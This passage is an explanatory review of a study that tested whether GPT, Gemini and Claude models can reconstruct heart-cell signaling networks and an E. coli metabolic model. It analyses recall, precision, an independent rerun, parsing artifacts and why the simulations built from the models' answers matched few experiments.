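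The missing test makes the study's mostly poor results more convincing, because the language models left out many of the connections even when they were given the right parts. They would probably have done worse with a realistic list.

But the fixed list may have made the task harder in one way. A language model can't add a protein needed to explain a connection, and it has to divide the pathway into the same steps as the curators did. For example, one of Gemini 2.0's answers had ADRB2 stimulating ADCY (adenylyl cyclase), which counts as an error if the reference network has the G protein in between.

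### No literature search

The language models apparently answered from what they had retained from training, whereas the people who built the reference networks worked from papers. Tewari and colleagues don't describe supplying papers with the prompt or giving the models access to a database or web search. On all three companies' APIs, web search is off unless a developer turns it on.

The 2026 prompt includes the phrase "supported by available literature", but a language model without a search tool can't check what the literature supports. It can only produce reactions that resemble what it has learned. In the next sentence of the prompt, the researchers also ask for "plausible interactions", which is a weaker standard because an arrow can be plausible without anyone having tested it.

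The study therefore tests memory more than research ability. A curator working from memory would also forget many reactions, and nobody would build a network model that way. But many people do ask a language model a question and accept the reply, so the test is relevant to ordinary use. It does not show whether search tools would improve the networks.

The answers also come without evidence, because the 2026 format has no field for a citation. In the 2025 version, Tewari and colleagues asked for PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the US government's index of biomedical literature, but found them "rarely accurate", without giving a count. A reaction can be right even if its PubMed ID is wrong, since it is easier for a model to reproduce the fact that one protein activates another than the eight-digit number of a paper about it. But without reliable citations, a scientist would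 have to find support for each reaction from scratch, which is much of the work that the language model was supposed to save.

### Reading free text in 2025

The 2025 version used nearly the same sequence of messages with GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. (In several places the text has "Claude 4.7", evidently a slip.) The main difference was that the researchers asked the models to "simply list" the two nodes and the effect, instead of requiring JSON. They saved the replies as text files and extracted the reactions with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text.

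Each language model wrote its list a little differently, so the patterns had to cover a range of phrasings. The researchers kept relationships with a direction and an effect, such as "stimulates", "down-regulates" or "generates". They discarded those without a direction and any that involved proteins or processes outside the network.

Under this kind of scoring, a language model could lose credit because it didn't know a reaction, or because it wrote the reaction in a form that the patterns didn't match. Switching to structured output largely removes the second problem. The switch also complicates any comparison between the 2025 and 2026 scores, because the researchers changed the language models and some of the wording at the same time.

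### The ReconBench rerun

In April 2026, Robert Amanfu published ReconBench, a rerun of the 2025 protocol, on his personal blog, *Welcome to Robert's Bytes*. He ran each of the older language models ten times, on the hypertrophy network only. His copy of the network has 107 nodes and 193 reactions, slightly more than the published count. The last two columns below are calculated from his percentages and the 193 reactions.

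| Language model | Recall | Precision | Reactions extracted per run | Found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.2% | 50.5% | about 219 | about 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.4% | 29.5% | about 160 | about 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2% | 44.4% | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

The Gemini result is a parsing artifact. Amanfu read the replies and found that Gemini had listed the two nodes and the effect, as the prompt required, in comma-separated entries such as "ADRB2, RAC1, Stimulated". His program searched for verbs like "stimulates" or for arrows, so it skipped nearly all of these entries. The percentages are consistent with a total of nine extracted reactions across all ten runs, four of them correct.

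The 2025 study may have underrated Gemini for the same reason, but the rerun doesn't establish that. Gemini was the weakest of the three models in 2025, yet its recall on this network was about 27%, so the original patterns must have matched many of its answers. Either Gemini used a different format then, or the original patterns were broader than Amanfu's. Finding out how many answers they missed, if any, would require the saved replies. Amanfu recommended a fixed output format as one remedy, and Tewari and colleagues used one in the version they published that July.

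The Claude figure is more useful. At 57.2%, it is very close to the top of the 26.70–58.12% range that Tewari and colleagues reported for hypertrophy in 2025, even though it came from someone else's code, run months later. GPT-4.1 scored much lower than the roughly 45% that Amanfu estimates for the original. He suggests that OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or that his program may have missed some of GPT-4.1's answers too.

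Amanfu misinterprets two of the numbers. He writes that GPT-4.1's reactions are right more often than not, but a precision of 29.5% means that about seven in ten were not in the reference network. He also says the 26.70–58.12% range covers all three networks, when it covers only hypertrophy. The second mistake is harmless because hypertrophy is the network he tested.

ReconBench is one person's blog post, and it isn't fully independent of the original study. Amanfu now works in data and machine learning at a financial technology company, but he did his PhD in Saucerman's laboratory and scored the answers against that laboratory's network. The rerun is decent evidence that the Claude 3.7 result is repeatable, but it can't show whether a different group of biologists would have drawn the same reference network.

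## How many of the known reactions did the language models recover?

GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 named between 72 and 122 of the 191 reactions in the reference hypertrophy network. Tewari and colleagues report recall, the share of a reference network's reactions that a model named. It ranged from 37.70% to 63.87% for hypertrophy, 24.07% to 60.49% for fibroblast activation and 29.07% to 64.53% for mechanosignaling.

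Each range covers all three language models. The ranges probably run from the worst single replicate to the best, because all six percentages correspond to whole numbers of reactions, and averages over ten replicates usually wouldn't.

This is far better than random guessing. The language models generated a few hundred reactions per network, and a random set of 300 from the 11,236 possible reactions would include about five of the 191 known ones.

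The paper also gives p-values below one in a billion for these results, but they show only that the language models missed some reactions. They come from t-tests that compare each model's ten scores with the reference network's recall, which is 100% by definition.

### A mismatch in the totals

Two of the three ranges don't fit the reaction counts in the paper. The fibroblast network has 134 reactions, and no whole number out of 134 gives 24.07%. The smallest total that fits both ends of the range is 162, with 39 reactions at the low end and 98 at the high end. For mechanosignaling, the paper gives 125 reactions, but the percentages fit 172, with 50 and 111 reactions. (Tan and colleagues also had 172 test experiments and 172 source papers for that network, apparently by coincidence.)

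AND rules are the likely reason. Netflux treats two nodes joined by an AND rule as the senders of a single reaction. The language models gave only one sender per reaction, so the researchers would have to split each such reference reaction into two sender–target pairs before comparing them. This could turn 125 reactions into 172 pairs. The fibroblast count was already uncertain, because *Multiscale Coupling of an Agent-Based Model of Tissue Fibrosis*, which reuses the network, gives 142 reactions instead of 134.

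The explanation is incomplete, because the hypertrophy network also has AND rules, yet its total is 191 either way. Perhaps its builders were already counting pairs. Tewari and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

Tan and colleagues used an AND rule for BNP, a hormone gene similar to ANP, because it needs several transcription factors at once. Splitting that rule would count each factor separately, giving genes like BNP more weight in recall. The language models did worst on gene regulation, so the split may have lowered their recall a little.

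### Which reactions were missing

The language models did best near the cell surface. On the hypertrophy network, all three did relatively well at matching hormones and growth factors to their receptors, such as EGF to the EGF receptor. They also recovered several well-known relays inside the cell:

- from the β-adrenergic receptor through cAMP to CREB
- from the enzyme phospholipase C through the small molecule diacylglycerol to protein kinase C
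- from PI3K through Akt to mTOR, which controls growth and protein production in many kinds of cell
- from calcium through calmodulin and calcineurin to NFAT, a transcription factor

The language models did worse at the other end of the network. They missed much of what controls the transcription factors c-Fos, c-Jun, MEF2 and NFAT, and the genes that change in a stressed heart, including ANP, BNP, SERCA and two genes for myosin, the motor protein of muscle. They also did poorly on reactions leading to cell size. NFAT appears in both the strong and the weak results, presumably because the models named its textbook link to calcineurin but not its other regulators.

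The results on the fibroblast network were similar. The language models consistently named receptor interactions, the cAMP pathway and the Ras–Raf–ERK pathway, which carries growth signals. They were unreliable on signals from AT1R, the angiotensin receptor that valsartan blocks, and on the link between the receptor for platelet-derived growth factor and the enzyme Abl. They also did poorly on collagen and the enzymes that break it down, which are central to scarring.

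On the mechanosignaling network, the language models recovered the core reactions for calcium and protein production. They missed many of the reactions through which stretch starts a signal and, again, much of the gene regulation.

A reaction also needs the right sign, because confusing stimulation with inhibition can reverse a prediction. In the hypertrophy reference, 26 of the 191 reactions (13.6%) are inhibitory. The share was lower for all three language models, at 8.3% for Claude, 9.5% for Gemini and 10.7% for GPT, according to a table that Tewari and colleagues prepared for the reviewers. The researchers concluded that any bias is minimal and differs from network to network.

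The reviewer had asked how accurate the directions were. Overall shares don't show this, because a language model could name the right proportion of inhibitory reactions but attach them to the wrong nodes. The paper defines a correct answer as a "node-to-node connection" found in the reference, so it is also unclear whether a reaction with the wrong sign counted as correct.

### How databases did on the same networks

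Saucerman's laboratory had already used these three networks to test databases of protein interactions. In *Benchmarking of protein interaction databases* (2023), Van de Graaf, Eggertsen and colleagues looked for the reference reactions in X2K, Reactome, Pathway Commons, OmniPath and Signor. Pathway Commons, which combines data from many other databases, had the highest recall.

| Reference network | Language models, lowest to highest | Pathway Commons |
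|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 72–122 of 191 (38–64%) | 137 of 193 (71%) |
| Fibroblast activation | 39–98 of 162 (24–60%) | 98 of 142 (69%) |
| Mechanosignaling | 50–111 of 172 (29–65%) | 85 of 125 (68%) |

The totals differ between the two studies, so a gap of a few points shouldn't be taken too seriously. Still, the database scored higher than the best language-model result on all three networks, and it gives the same answer every time. A scientist who has a list of genes and wants a first draft of a network would probably do better to start with the database.

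The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language models, which apparently answered from memory, while a database stores what people have found. A database can also achieve high recall just by containing many interactions. For models working from memory, coming within ten points of the database's recall is fairly impressive.

Van de Graaf and colleagues also found that the databases covered central pathways common to many cells well, but covered tissue-specific reactions and gene regulation less well. The language models had much the same weaknesses, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to how language models work.

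### Why those reactions?

In their reply to the reviewers, Tewari and colleagues suggest that the missing reactions are often specific to one cell type. The curators built each reference network from experiments on particular cells. A language model presumably learns from papers about every kind of cell, so it probably learns reactions common to most cells more easily than those found only in heart muscle.

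The database results support this, since the databases aren't specific to the heart either. But another explanation would also fit both studies. The curators may have had to rely most on their own judgment for reactions far from the receptor, and a different group might have drawn those reactions differently. Part of the shortfall would then come from the reference networks. The two studies can't separate these explanations, because they used the same three networks.

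Tewari and colleagues also point out that the stretch-sensitive proteins are less well understood. One disputed case in Tan and colleagues' network is NHE, a protein that exchanges sodium for hydrogen ions across the cell membrane. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether its response to stretch depends on two hormone receptors, only one of them, or neither. A language model asked for direct interactions supported by the literature would be right to leave out an arrow from stretch to NHE.

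However, that explains only a handful of omissions, since even the best-scoring model on this network missed 61 of 172 reactions. Thin literature is also a poor explanation for the trouble with ANP and AT1R, which researchers have studied for decades. For ANP, the problem may be the kind of research published. Measuring whether the gene becomes more active is much easier than proving which transcription factor is responsible, so a language model could have been trained on many papers about ANP but few about the reactions that lead to it.

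The word "direct" in the prompt probably made the language models miss some reactions, especially those leading to cell size. It seems unlikely to be a major cause of the misses, because Tan and colleagues also required direct interactions when they built their network. The models also often missed reactions in which a transcription factor attaches to a gene's DNA, even though these are direct.

### Precision and F1

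Wrong answers do not lower recall. A language model that named all 11,236 possible arrows in the hypertrophy network would have a recall of 100% but be useless. The reviewer who called the simulations meaningless made a similar objection to the preprint, which reported only recall. The reviewer wrote that if wrong reactions far outnumber correct ones, they could mislead researchers or make them lose confidence in the answers.

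The researchers responded by adding several measures, including precision, the share of the reactions named by the language model that are in the reference network. They also calculated F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{named}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{in reference}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

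F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It equals twice the number of correct reactions, divided by the sum of the number of reactions the model named and the number in the reference.

Accuracy, the share of all possible arrows classified correctly, isn't a useful measure here. The hypertrophy network lacks 11,045 of the 11,236 possible arrows, so a language model that named none would still be 98.3% accurate. Tewari and colleagues included such a "null predictor" in their results to show this.

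The table below compares it with two invented answers. Their numbers of correct reactions are the real lowest and highest for this network, but the numbers of reactions they name are made up to give both answers the same F1.

| Answer | Named | Correct | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 98.3% |
| Long list | 297 | 122 | 64% | 41% | 50% | 97.8% |
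| Short list | 97 | 72 | 38% | 74% | 50% | 98.7% |

The long list contains 122 correct reactions and is still less "accurate" than no answer.

Gemini's precision was generally much higher than Claude's or GPT's, but F1 was about the same for all three language models, so Gemini's recall must have been lower. It gave fewer reactions, and a larger share of them were correct.

Claude and GPT named more reactions than the reference networks contain, so their precision was lower than their recall, because precision divides the same number of correct reactions by a larger total. On the hypertrophy network, each named more than 191 reactions on average, of which no more than 122 could have been correct. At least a third of the reactions in a typical answer were therefore missing from the reference.

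The language models have similar F1 scores but suit different uses. A curator who plans to check every reaction might prefer the long list, since checking a suggestion is usually easier than noticing that something is missing. Someone who wants to use the answer unchecked would be better off with Gemini's.

### Are the other reactions wrong?

Precision is only as reliable as the reference network, as the reviewer also pointed out, because some "false positives" might be real interactions that the curators overlooked. The reviewer suggested that finding these interactions could be one of the most important contributions of language models.

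Tewari and colleagues agreed. The reference networks date from 2012, 2016 and 2017, and experimenters may have confirmed some of the extra reactions since then. But the researchers did not report checking any of them against the literature, so they have not answered the objection.

The hypertrophy reference certainly lacks some real reactions. Van de Graaf and colleagues searched two of the databases for additions that would improve its predictions, and the results pointed to two important ones: protein kinase C attaching phosphate groups to itself, and the enzyme CaMKII attaching them to CREB. Naming either reaction would have lowered a language model's precision even though the answer was correct.

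Other extra reactions are probably less valuable. Some will be shortcuts that skip a step in the reference, or guesses made to meet the prompt's minimum of one reaction per node. Others may occur in a tumor or a liver cell but not in the heart.

In the invented long list above, 175 reactions are missing from the reference, and the true precision depends heavily on how many of them are real. If a third were real, precision would rise from 41% to about 61%. If nearly all were shortcuts or guesses, 41% would be about right. Curators could estimate the real share to within about ten percentage points by checking a random sample of 100. The sample should also include random pairs of nodes, so that the curators don't know which reactions came from a language model.

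### Do the answers agree?

Together, the 30 hypertrophy answers, ten from each language model, included 158 of the 191 reference reactions (83%) and missed 33. The highest-scoring answer missed 69, but 36 of those appeared in other answers, so a single run understates what the language models can produce.

The second reviewer asked whether merging the three language models' answers would make a more accurate network. Combining all the answers would raise recall to 83%, but would also include every mistake from all 30 runs. A vote might work better, such as keeping only the reactions that appear in at least five runs out of ten, but the researchers don't report trying this.

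The researchers found that Claude and GPT share many of their false positives, and thought these might be worth investigating as recent discoveries. That is a sensible place to look first, but the agreement is weak evidence that the reactions are real. The two models probably learned from many of the same papers, and they answered the same prompt, so they could easily take the same shortcut.

The researchers assessed a language model's calibration by comparing the share of its runs in which a reaction appeared with how often such reactions were in the reference network. With perfect calibration, 90% of the reactions that appeared in nine out of ten runs would be in the network.

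Apart from the effect of temperature, the main difficulty is again that the reference list is incomplete. If a language model names a real but unlisted reaction in all ten runs, the analysis counts it as a confident mistake, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

The second reviewer also asked for the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard summary of how precision changes as a system becomes less selective. The researchers replied that there was no defensible threshold to vary, since a reaction is either in the answer or not. But their own confidence measure would have provided one: they could have calculated precision and recall for reactions that appeared in at least one run, at least two runs, and so on up to ten. That would have shown a curator how much repeated runs can improve precision. The answers are public, so someone else could still do this.

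### Had the language models seen the answers?

The reference networks may have been in the language models' training data. Tan and colleagues published their network in an open-access journal in 2017, with the full list of reactions in a supplementary spreadsheet. A language model can fairly learn from the experiments that the curators read, but if it memorized the finished list, its recall doesn't show how well it could draft a new network.

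Tewari and colleagues don't report testing for memorization, and outsiders can't check directly because the companies don't publish full lists of their training data. The pattern of mistakes suggests that memorization wasn't a large factor. The spreadsheet lists the reactions that control genes alongside the receptor reactions, so a language model that had memorized it should do about equally well on both. The prompts also used official gene symbols, which often differ from the names in the network. For example, Tan and colleagues' paper calls the angiotensin receptor AT1R, but its gene symbol is AGTR1.

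Any memorization would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they are so low. It could be a bigger problem for later comparisons, because the more people write about these three networks online, the more likely future language models are to have seen the answers. Their recall could then rise without any improvement in their ability to draft a network. A newly built, unpublished network would be a cleaner test.

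## Why did the simulations match so few experiments?

Tewari and colleagues asked language models which nodes act on which, turned the answers into a simulation, and scored the simulation. They did not ask the models to predict what happens to a heart cell when someone adds a drug or stretches the cell. GPT, Gemini and Claude might do better or worse if asked to predict the result of an experiment directly.

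The simulations did badly on all three networks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Reference network | Test experiments | Language models' networks, lowest to highest | Hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 114 | 7–38 (6.14–33.33%) | 108 (94.74%) |
| Fibroblast activation | 83 | 14–18 (16.87–21.69%) | 68 (81.93%) |
| Mechanosignaling | 172 | 10–25 (5.81–14.53%) | 133 (77.33%) |

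The language models' mechanosignaling percentages, like the hand-built network's, fit 172 experiments and not the 171 in the paper.

The best of the 90 networks only matched random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. A network with broken connections predicts "no change" again and again, and most of the test experiments probably found a change, so scores below chance don't mean that the language models had the biology backwards.

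### The genes of a stressed heart

When an adult heart is under stress, its muscle cells partly return to a pattern of gene activity from before birth, called the fetal gene program. Tan and colleagues describe it as a hallmark of cardiac stress. Tewari and colleagues used it for a small test of the hypertrophy networks before running all 114 experiments. They simulated two stimuli, isoproterenol and angiotensin II. Angiotensin II is a hormone that raises blood pressure and acts on the receptor AT1R.

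The hand-built model correctly predicts eight responses to one or both of these stimuli. It predicts increases in the hormone genes ANP and BNP, the transcription factor GATA4, the muscle proteins β-myosin and skeletal α-actin, and cell size. It predicts decreases in the calcium pump SERCA and in α-myosin, a faster form of the muscle's motor protein. The language models' networks reproduced only parts of this pattern. Their best result was the effect of isoproterenol on ANP in GPT's network.

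This test is especially hard for them because it measures the far end of the network, where the language models missed the most reactions. If a network has no arrow leading to BNP, BNP can't respond to anything, even if every step from the receptor to the transcription factors is right. To reproduce the two decreases, a network also needs an inhibitory arrow somewhere along the path.

Answering "increase" every time would have done better than the simulations, getting six of the eight responses right without any network. Tewari and colleagues don't report how this rule would do on the full set of experiments. The comparison would also be useful for the hand-built models, since a test made up mostly of increases is easier to pass than it looks.

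### How missing reactions break a path

Suppose that the path from a drug to a gene has five links, and that a language model recovers each link with a probability of 0.64, which is about the highest recall on any of the three signaling networks. If the links are independent, the chance of recovering the whole path is

$$0.64^5\approx 0.11$$

So about 11% of such paths would survive, although the network contains nearly two-thirds of the right reactions. The chance falls quickly as paths get longer or recall gets worse:

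| Recall | 3 links | 5 links | 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 64% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| 83% | 57% | 39% | 27% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% |

A seven-link path is realistic, since the route from isoproterenol through cAMP and CREB to a gene has that many links. Recall would have to be about 87% for half of all five-link paths to remain intact.

The 83% row shows roughly the recall of all 30 hypertrophy answers combined. Tewari and colleagues don't report simulating that combined network. The table suggests it would do much better than any single answer, at least after pruning, though it would still lose most of the longer paths.

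Tewari and colleagues give the same explanation but hedge it, writing that gaps in critical pathways "likely limited" the accuracy of the simulations. They could have been more confident about the scores above, which come from pruned networks. The researchers used these to keep the reference network's AND rules. A pruned network is the hand-built model with pieces missing, no extra arrows, and the same parameter values. Since the complete model matches 77% to 95% of the experiments, the missing pieces must account for nearly all of the difference. The only other possible cause is that some reactions with the wrong sign counted as matches and stayed in.

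### What the five-link example leaves out

Real signaling networks have backup routes. A single five-link route from a drug to a gene has an 11% chance of surviving. With two separate routes, the chance that at least one survives is 20%, and with five it is 43%. Routes often share links, which makes the backup less useful. According to the review *The Microenvironment of the Pathogenesis of Cardiac Hypertrophy*, Ryall and colleagues found that the hypertrophy network is shaped like a bow tie, with signals from many receptors coming together at a protein called Ras and then spreading out through partly redundant pathways. A language model that misses the links around Ras would lose many routes at once.

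Backup routes protect the network against the loss of a single reaction. In *Context-specific network modeling identifies new crosstalk in β-adrenergic cardiac hypertrophy*, Khalilimeybodi and colleagues deleted 174 reactions from the hypertrophy network, one at a time, and after each deletion tested the model on 75 results from experiments with isoproterenol. Only 40 of the deletions changed the model's accuracy. Those with the largest effect removed reactions between the receptor and protein kinase A, which the language models recovered fairly well.

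The best of the language models' hypertrophy networks lacked 69 reactions at the same time, and a backup route can't compensate for a missing reaction if it has a gap as well. The combined damage could therefore be far worse than the sum of the damage from deleting each reaction alone. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues found something similar when they varied the EC50s of all 174 reactions together. Thirty-five reactions had a considerable influence on accuracy, all of them mainly in combination with others.

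The example also gives every link the same chance of recovery, but the language models were much better at recovering links near the cell surface than near the genes. If the chances along a path are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is still 0.64, but the whole path is recovered only 3% of the time. Differences between paths can instead raise the share recovered. A language model that recovers some textbook pathways completely and misses others completely will keep more than 11% of them. Both kinds of unevenness probably occurred here. The language models recovered the chain from calcium to the transcription factor NFAT, for instance, but missed much of what lies between the transcription factors and the genes.

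The position of the missing links seems to matter at least as much as their number. The highest recall was almost the same for hypertrophy (63.87%) and mechanosignaling (64.53%), but the best hypertrophy network matched 33% of its experiments and the best mechanosignaling network only 15%.

Two differences between the tests could explain this. The hypertrophy network has 17 inputs, many of them hormones and growth factors, and the language models were good at matching those to their receptors. In the mechanosignaling tests, every signal starts with stretch, which acts through nine sensors, and the language models missed many of those links. If stretch has no effect on the sensors, no signal reaches the rest of the network.

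The results of the mechanosignaling experiments are also harder for a network to predict. In 120 of the 172, researchers both stretched the cells and blocked a node. To predict such a result, the simulation first has to carry the stretch signal to the measured node. If that node is already inactive, blocking something upstream can't reduce its activity any further, so the simulation predicts "no change". The original hypertrophy experiments only involved adding a stimulus.

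AND rules are a further complication. If a gene needs three transcription factors together, and a language model names each link with a probability of 0.64, it names all three only 26% of the time. Tewari and colleagues don't explain what their program did when a language model had named only one or two of the links. If the rule still required a missing input, the gene could never respond. If the program dropped that input from the rule, the gene would respond too easily.

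Missing links are probably a bigger problem than wrong rules. Even with every AND changed to an OR, the hand-built mechanosignaling network matched 51% of its experiments, far more than any of the language models' networks did.

A fairly simple control would separate the effect of how many links are missing from the effect of which ones are missing. The researchers could delete 69 reactions at random from the hand-built hypertrophy network, repeat this a few hundred times, and compare the scores with those of the language models' best network. If the random deletions did less damage, the language models' gaps must be in unusually important places. The researchers could also restore the missing reactions one by one to find which a human curator should add first, but they don't report doing either test.

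### Is 6% the score of a network that does nothing?

A network in which no signal gets anywhere doesn't score zero, because it still gets credit for every "no change" experiment in the test.

The lowest scores in the UVA study look very much like this. They are identical in the 2025 and 2026 versions, although the researchers used different language models:

| Reference network | 2025 version | 2026 version |
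|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 7–30 of 114 | 7–38 of 114 |
| Fibroblast activation | 14–18 of 83 | 14–18 of 83 |
| Mechanosignaling | 10 of 172 | 10–25 of 172 |

If the worst networks were making real but mostly wrong predictions, the worst score should have varied a little between versions. More likely, 7, 14 and 10 are the numbers of "no change" experiments in the three tests. Tewari and colleagues don't say this, so it is only an inference from their percentages.

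The mechanosignaling figures are the best evidence for this explanation. The 2025 version gives a single percentage for mechanosignaling but ranges for the other networks, which suggests that all 30 mechanosignaling networks (ten from each language model) had the same score. Yet their recall ran from 24% to 48%, so some contained about twice as many correct reactions as others. Networks that different are unlikely to have all matched exactly ten experiments unless none of them responded to stretch.

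Tan and colleagues' hand-built model predicted seven effects that experimenters didn't see, which suggests that the test contains at least seven "no change" results. The lowest score of ten is consistent with that, whereas a lowest score of five would have ruled the inference out. This is a weak check, because many other scores would also have passed it.

The inference is least convincing for hypertrophy, because all the language models recovered some links between hormones and receptors. Some of the hypertrophy experiments measured nodes in the middle of the network, and at least a few of these should respond even in a poor network.

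The way a simulated dose enters the network may explain part of the mismatch. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues count 191 reactions and describe 174 of them as intermediate. The other 17 apparently have no sender and only set the level of an input. A language model had to name two nodes for each reaction, so it couldn't have supplied these 17. The researchers must have added at least some of them, or no network would have responded to anything, but they don't describe this step.

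Another possibility is that some numbers in the 2026 version are left over from 2025. Both give the same fibroblast range, and both say that GPT's version did best on isoproterenol and ANP. Leftover text would explain those two matches, but not the lowest scores for hypertrophy and mechanosignaling, because the researchers updated the highest scores in the same ranges.

Anyone with the lists of test experiments could settle the question by counting the "no change" labels. Tan and colleagues published theirs as a supplementary spreadsheet. Running each hand-built model with all the links between its nodes deleted should give the same answer.

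If the inference is right, a network that scored 6% predicted no changes at all and matched only the experiments that found none, so the score doesn't show that the language model knew enough to predict one experiment in sixteen. The lowest fibroblast score, 17%, would be no better than the 6% for hypertrophy, because the fibroblast test would contain more "no change" results. Recall can fall to zero, so comparing the 24–65% recall for reactions directly with the 6–33% of experiments matched is misleading.

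The highest scores also look different without the "no change" experiments. The hypertrophy test had 107 real changes to predict, and the best network got between 31 and 38 of them right, depending on how many "no change" results it also predicted correctly. The range was 4 to 18 out of 69 for fibroblast activation and 15 to 25 out of 162 for mechanosignaling. So the best hypertrophy network carried some signals to the right places, but the best fibroblast network may have predicted only four more experiments correctly than a network with no arrows.

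The networks' usefulness also depends on how they failed. A network that predicts few changes but is usually right about them could still help a scientist, who could use those predictions and ignore the rest, while one that often predicts the wrong direction would mislead them. Pruned networks are more likely to be the first kind, since every path in them also exists in the hand-built model. But Tewari and colleagues report only total accuracy, not how often a network was right when it predicted a change.

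Even the cautious kind of simulation could mislead someone testing drug targets. It would show "no change" for most of them, and the person might abandon a good target only because the simulation had lost the path.

### What happened when the extra reactions stayed in

Pruning removes useful reactions along with wrong ones. If a language model omits the G protein and links a receptor directly to adenylyl cyclase, pruning removes that link and the signal stops at the receptor. In the full network, the link would still carry the signal to adenylyl cyclase.

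A scientist who asked a language model for a new network would also have nothing to prune it against. They would get the full network, so its score is more relevant to practical use.

Tewari and colleagues therefore also simulated the full networks, using the same experiments. The full networks were substantially larger than the hand-built ones on average, with Claude and GPT adding the most. Keeping the extra reactions gave "only marginal improvements, and in some cases reduced accuracy" for hypertrophy and mechanosignaling, but a substantial gain for fibroblast activation. The main text gives no numbers for these results. The 6–33% in the abstract is for pruned networks, though the abstract doesn't mention pruning. That range probably understates how well the full fibroblast networks did.

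Unsurprisingly, extra reactions usually fail to help. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues tried adding every possible arrow to the hypertrophy model, one at a time, as an alternative input joined by an OR rule. Of 11,236 additions, 39% lowered the model's accuracy on the isoproterenol experiments, 58% made no difference and only 2.7% raised it. But that model already worked. A network that responds to almost nothing has little accuracy to lose, and a new arrow might happen to fill a gap in it.

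The missing AND rules probably also reduced the number of experiments the full networks matched. Extra reactions have no counterpart in the reference network to supply a rule, so Netflux treats them as alternatives to other reactions with the same target. In a dense network of alternatives, signals get through easily, but blocking one node has little effect because many others can replace it. This would reduce matches most in the mechanosignaling test, where most experiments involve a blocked node.

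The fibroblast exception is harder to interpret. The most favorable explanation is that the language models produced more correct information about fibroblasts than their recall suggests. Some of their extra reactions could be shortcuts that correctly link a cause to its effect, or real interactions that the curators left out. Pruning would then have removed correct information, and the method would partly explain the low fibroblast scores in the headline range.

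A less favorable explanation is that the extra arrows just made more nodes respond. If only 14 of the 83 fibroblast experiments found no change, almost any network that reacts to everything would match more of them than one that reacts to nothing. Most stimuli in these networks increase activity, so a dense network would predict many increases and often be right, even with many of its arrows in the wrong places. Tewari and colleagues suggest that the greater density may have contributed.

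But density can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's and GPT's networks were also larger than the hand-built ones for hypertrophy and mechanosignaling, where the extra reactions barely helped. For mechanosignaling, stretch may never have been properly connected to the network, so the extra reactions downstream had no signal to pass on. That doesn't explain hypertrophy, where the language models did well on the receptors. The answer may depend on details of the fibroblast experiments, such as which nodes they measured and how many of the results were increases.

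A good control would be to add random reactions to each pruned fibroblast network, matching the language model's additions in number and in the proportion that are inhibitory. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from density alone. If it rose much less, the language models' "false positives" would contain real information about how fibroblasts behave, and curators would have good reason to review them.

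## Did bacterial metabolism give the same result?

The language models recovered far more of the reference reactions in bacterial metabolism than in the heart-cell networks, but most of the resulting simulations still failed. Tewari and colleagues added this experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) after a reviewer objected that three signaling networks were too few. The reviewer pointed out that biologists have already mapped many other pathways, and suggested taking metabolic and gene-regulation networks from databases such as KEGG, Reactome and BioCyc.

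Tewari and colleagues agreed that three networks weren't comprehensive. They still wanted to use predictive models rather than databases as references, so they chose a metabolic model that could already be run.

Their reason is weaker for metabolism than for signaling. *A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12* describes a working model that researchers derived directly from EcoCyc, the *E. coli* database in the BioCyc collection. The databases could also have served for the first half of the test, which only compares lists of reactions. The new experiment partly addresses the objection because it covers a different kind of network, from outside Saucerman's laboratory, but it adds only one network.

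### Chemical equations instead of arrows

Metabolism is the chemistry by which a cell gets energy from nutrients and turns them into parts of itself. A reaction in a signaling network only says that one node stimulates or inhibits another. In a metabolic network, it is a chemical equation, with the substrates that the reaction uses up, the products it makes, and the exact proportions of each. For example, the enzyme adenylate kinase works on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and on two forms of it with less energy, ADP and AMP:

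$$\text{ATP}+\text{AMP}\rightleftharpoons 2\,\text{ADP}$$

The 2 is needed to balance the atoms on the two sides. The double arrow means the reaction can run in either direction, depending on what the cell has more of. Other reactions run in only one direction.

Metabolic reactions also compete for material. When one reaction uses a molecule of ATP, that molecule is no longer available to the others. The equations in the signaling models have no such limit, so one node can stimulate a dozen others without using anything up.

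### The reference model and the prompt

The reference was a small "core" model of *E. coli* that Orth, Fleming and Palsson published in 2010. It has 95 reactions, 72 metabolites (the molecules that take part in those reactions) and 137 genes. Its main pathways are glycolysis, which splits sugar into smaller pieces, and the tricarboxylic acid (TCA) cycle, which extracts energy from those pieces. It also covers respiration, fermentation and a few related processes. Tewari and colleagues downloaded it from BiGG, a database of metabolic models.

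The prompts contained only the metabolic model's genes, and 26 of its 95 reactions have no gene. In the model file, *e coli core*, 20 of these 26 move a molecule into or out of the simulated surroundings, and four carry one across the cell membrane. The other two represent growth and the ATP that a cell spends just to stay alive. Three more reactions have only a placeholder gene. The researchers scored the language models on the remaining 66.

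The researchers used the same three language models and the same method as for signaling. This time they asked the models for each reaction's substrates and products, with the amounts, in BiGG's notation, and for a true-or-false label for whether the reaction is reversible.

Bacterial metabolism is an easier test in one respect, because many bacterial gene names practically identify the reaction. The gene *pgk*, for instance, is short for phosphoglycerate kinase, an enzyme whose equation is in any biochemistry textbook. In the hypertrophy network, by contrast, the name ADRB2 doesn't indicate which other nodes the receptor acts on. Higher recall in metabolism is therefore not clear evidence that the language models encode more knowledge of metabolism than of hypertrophy.

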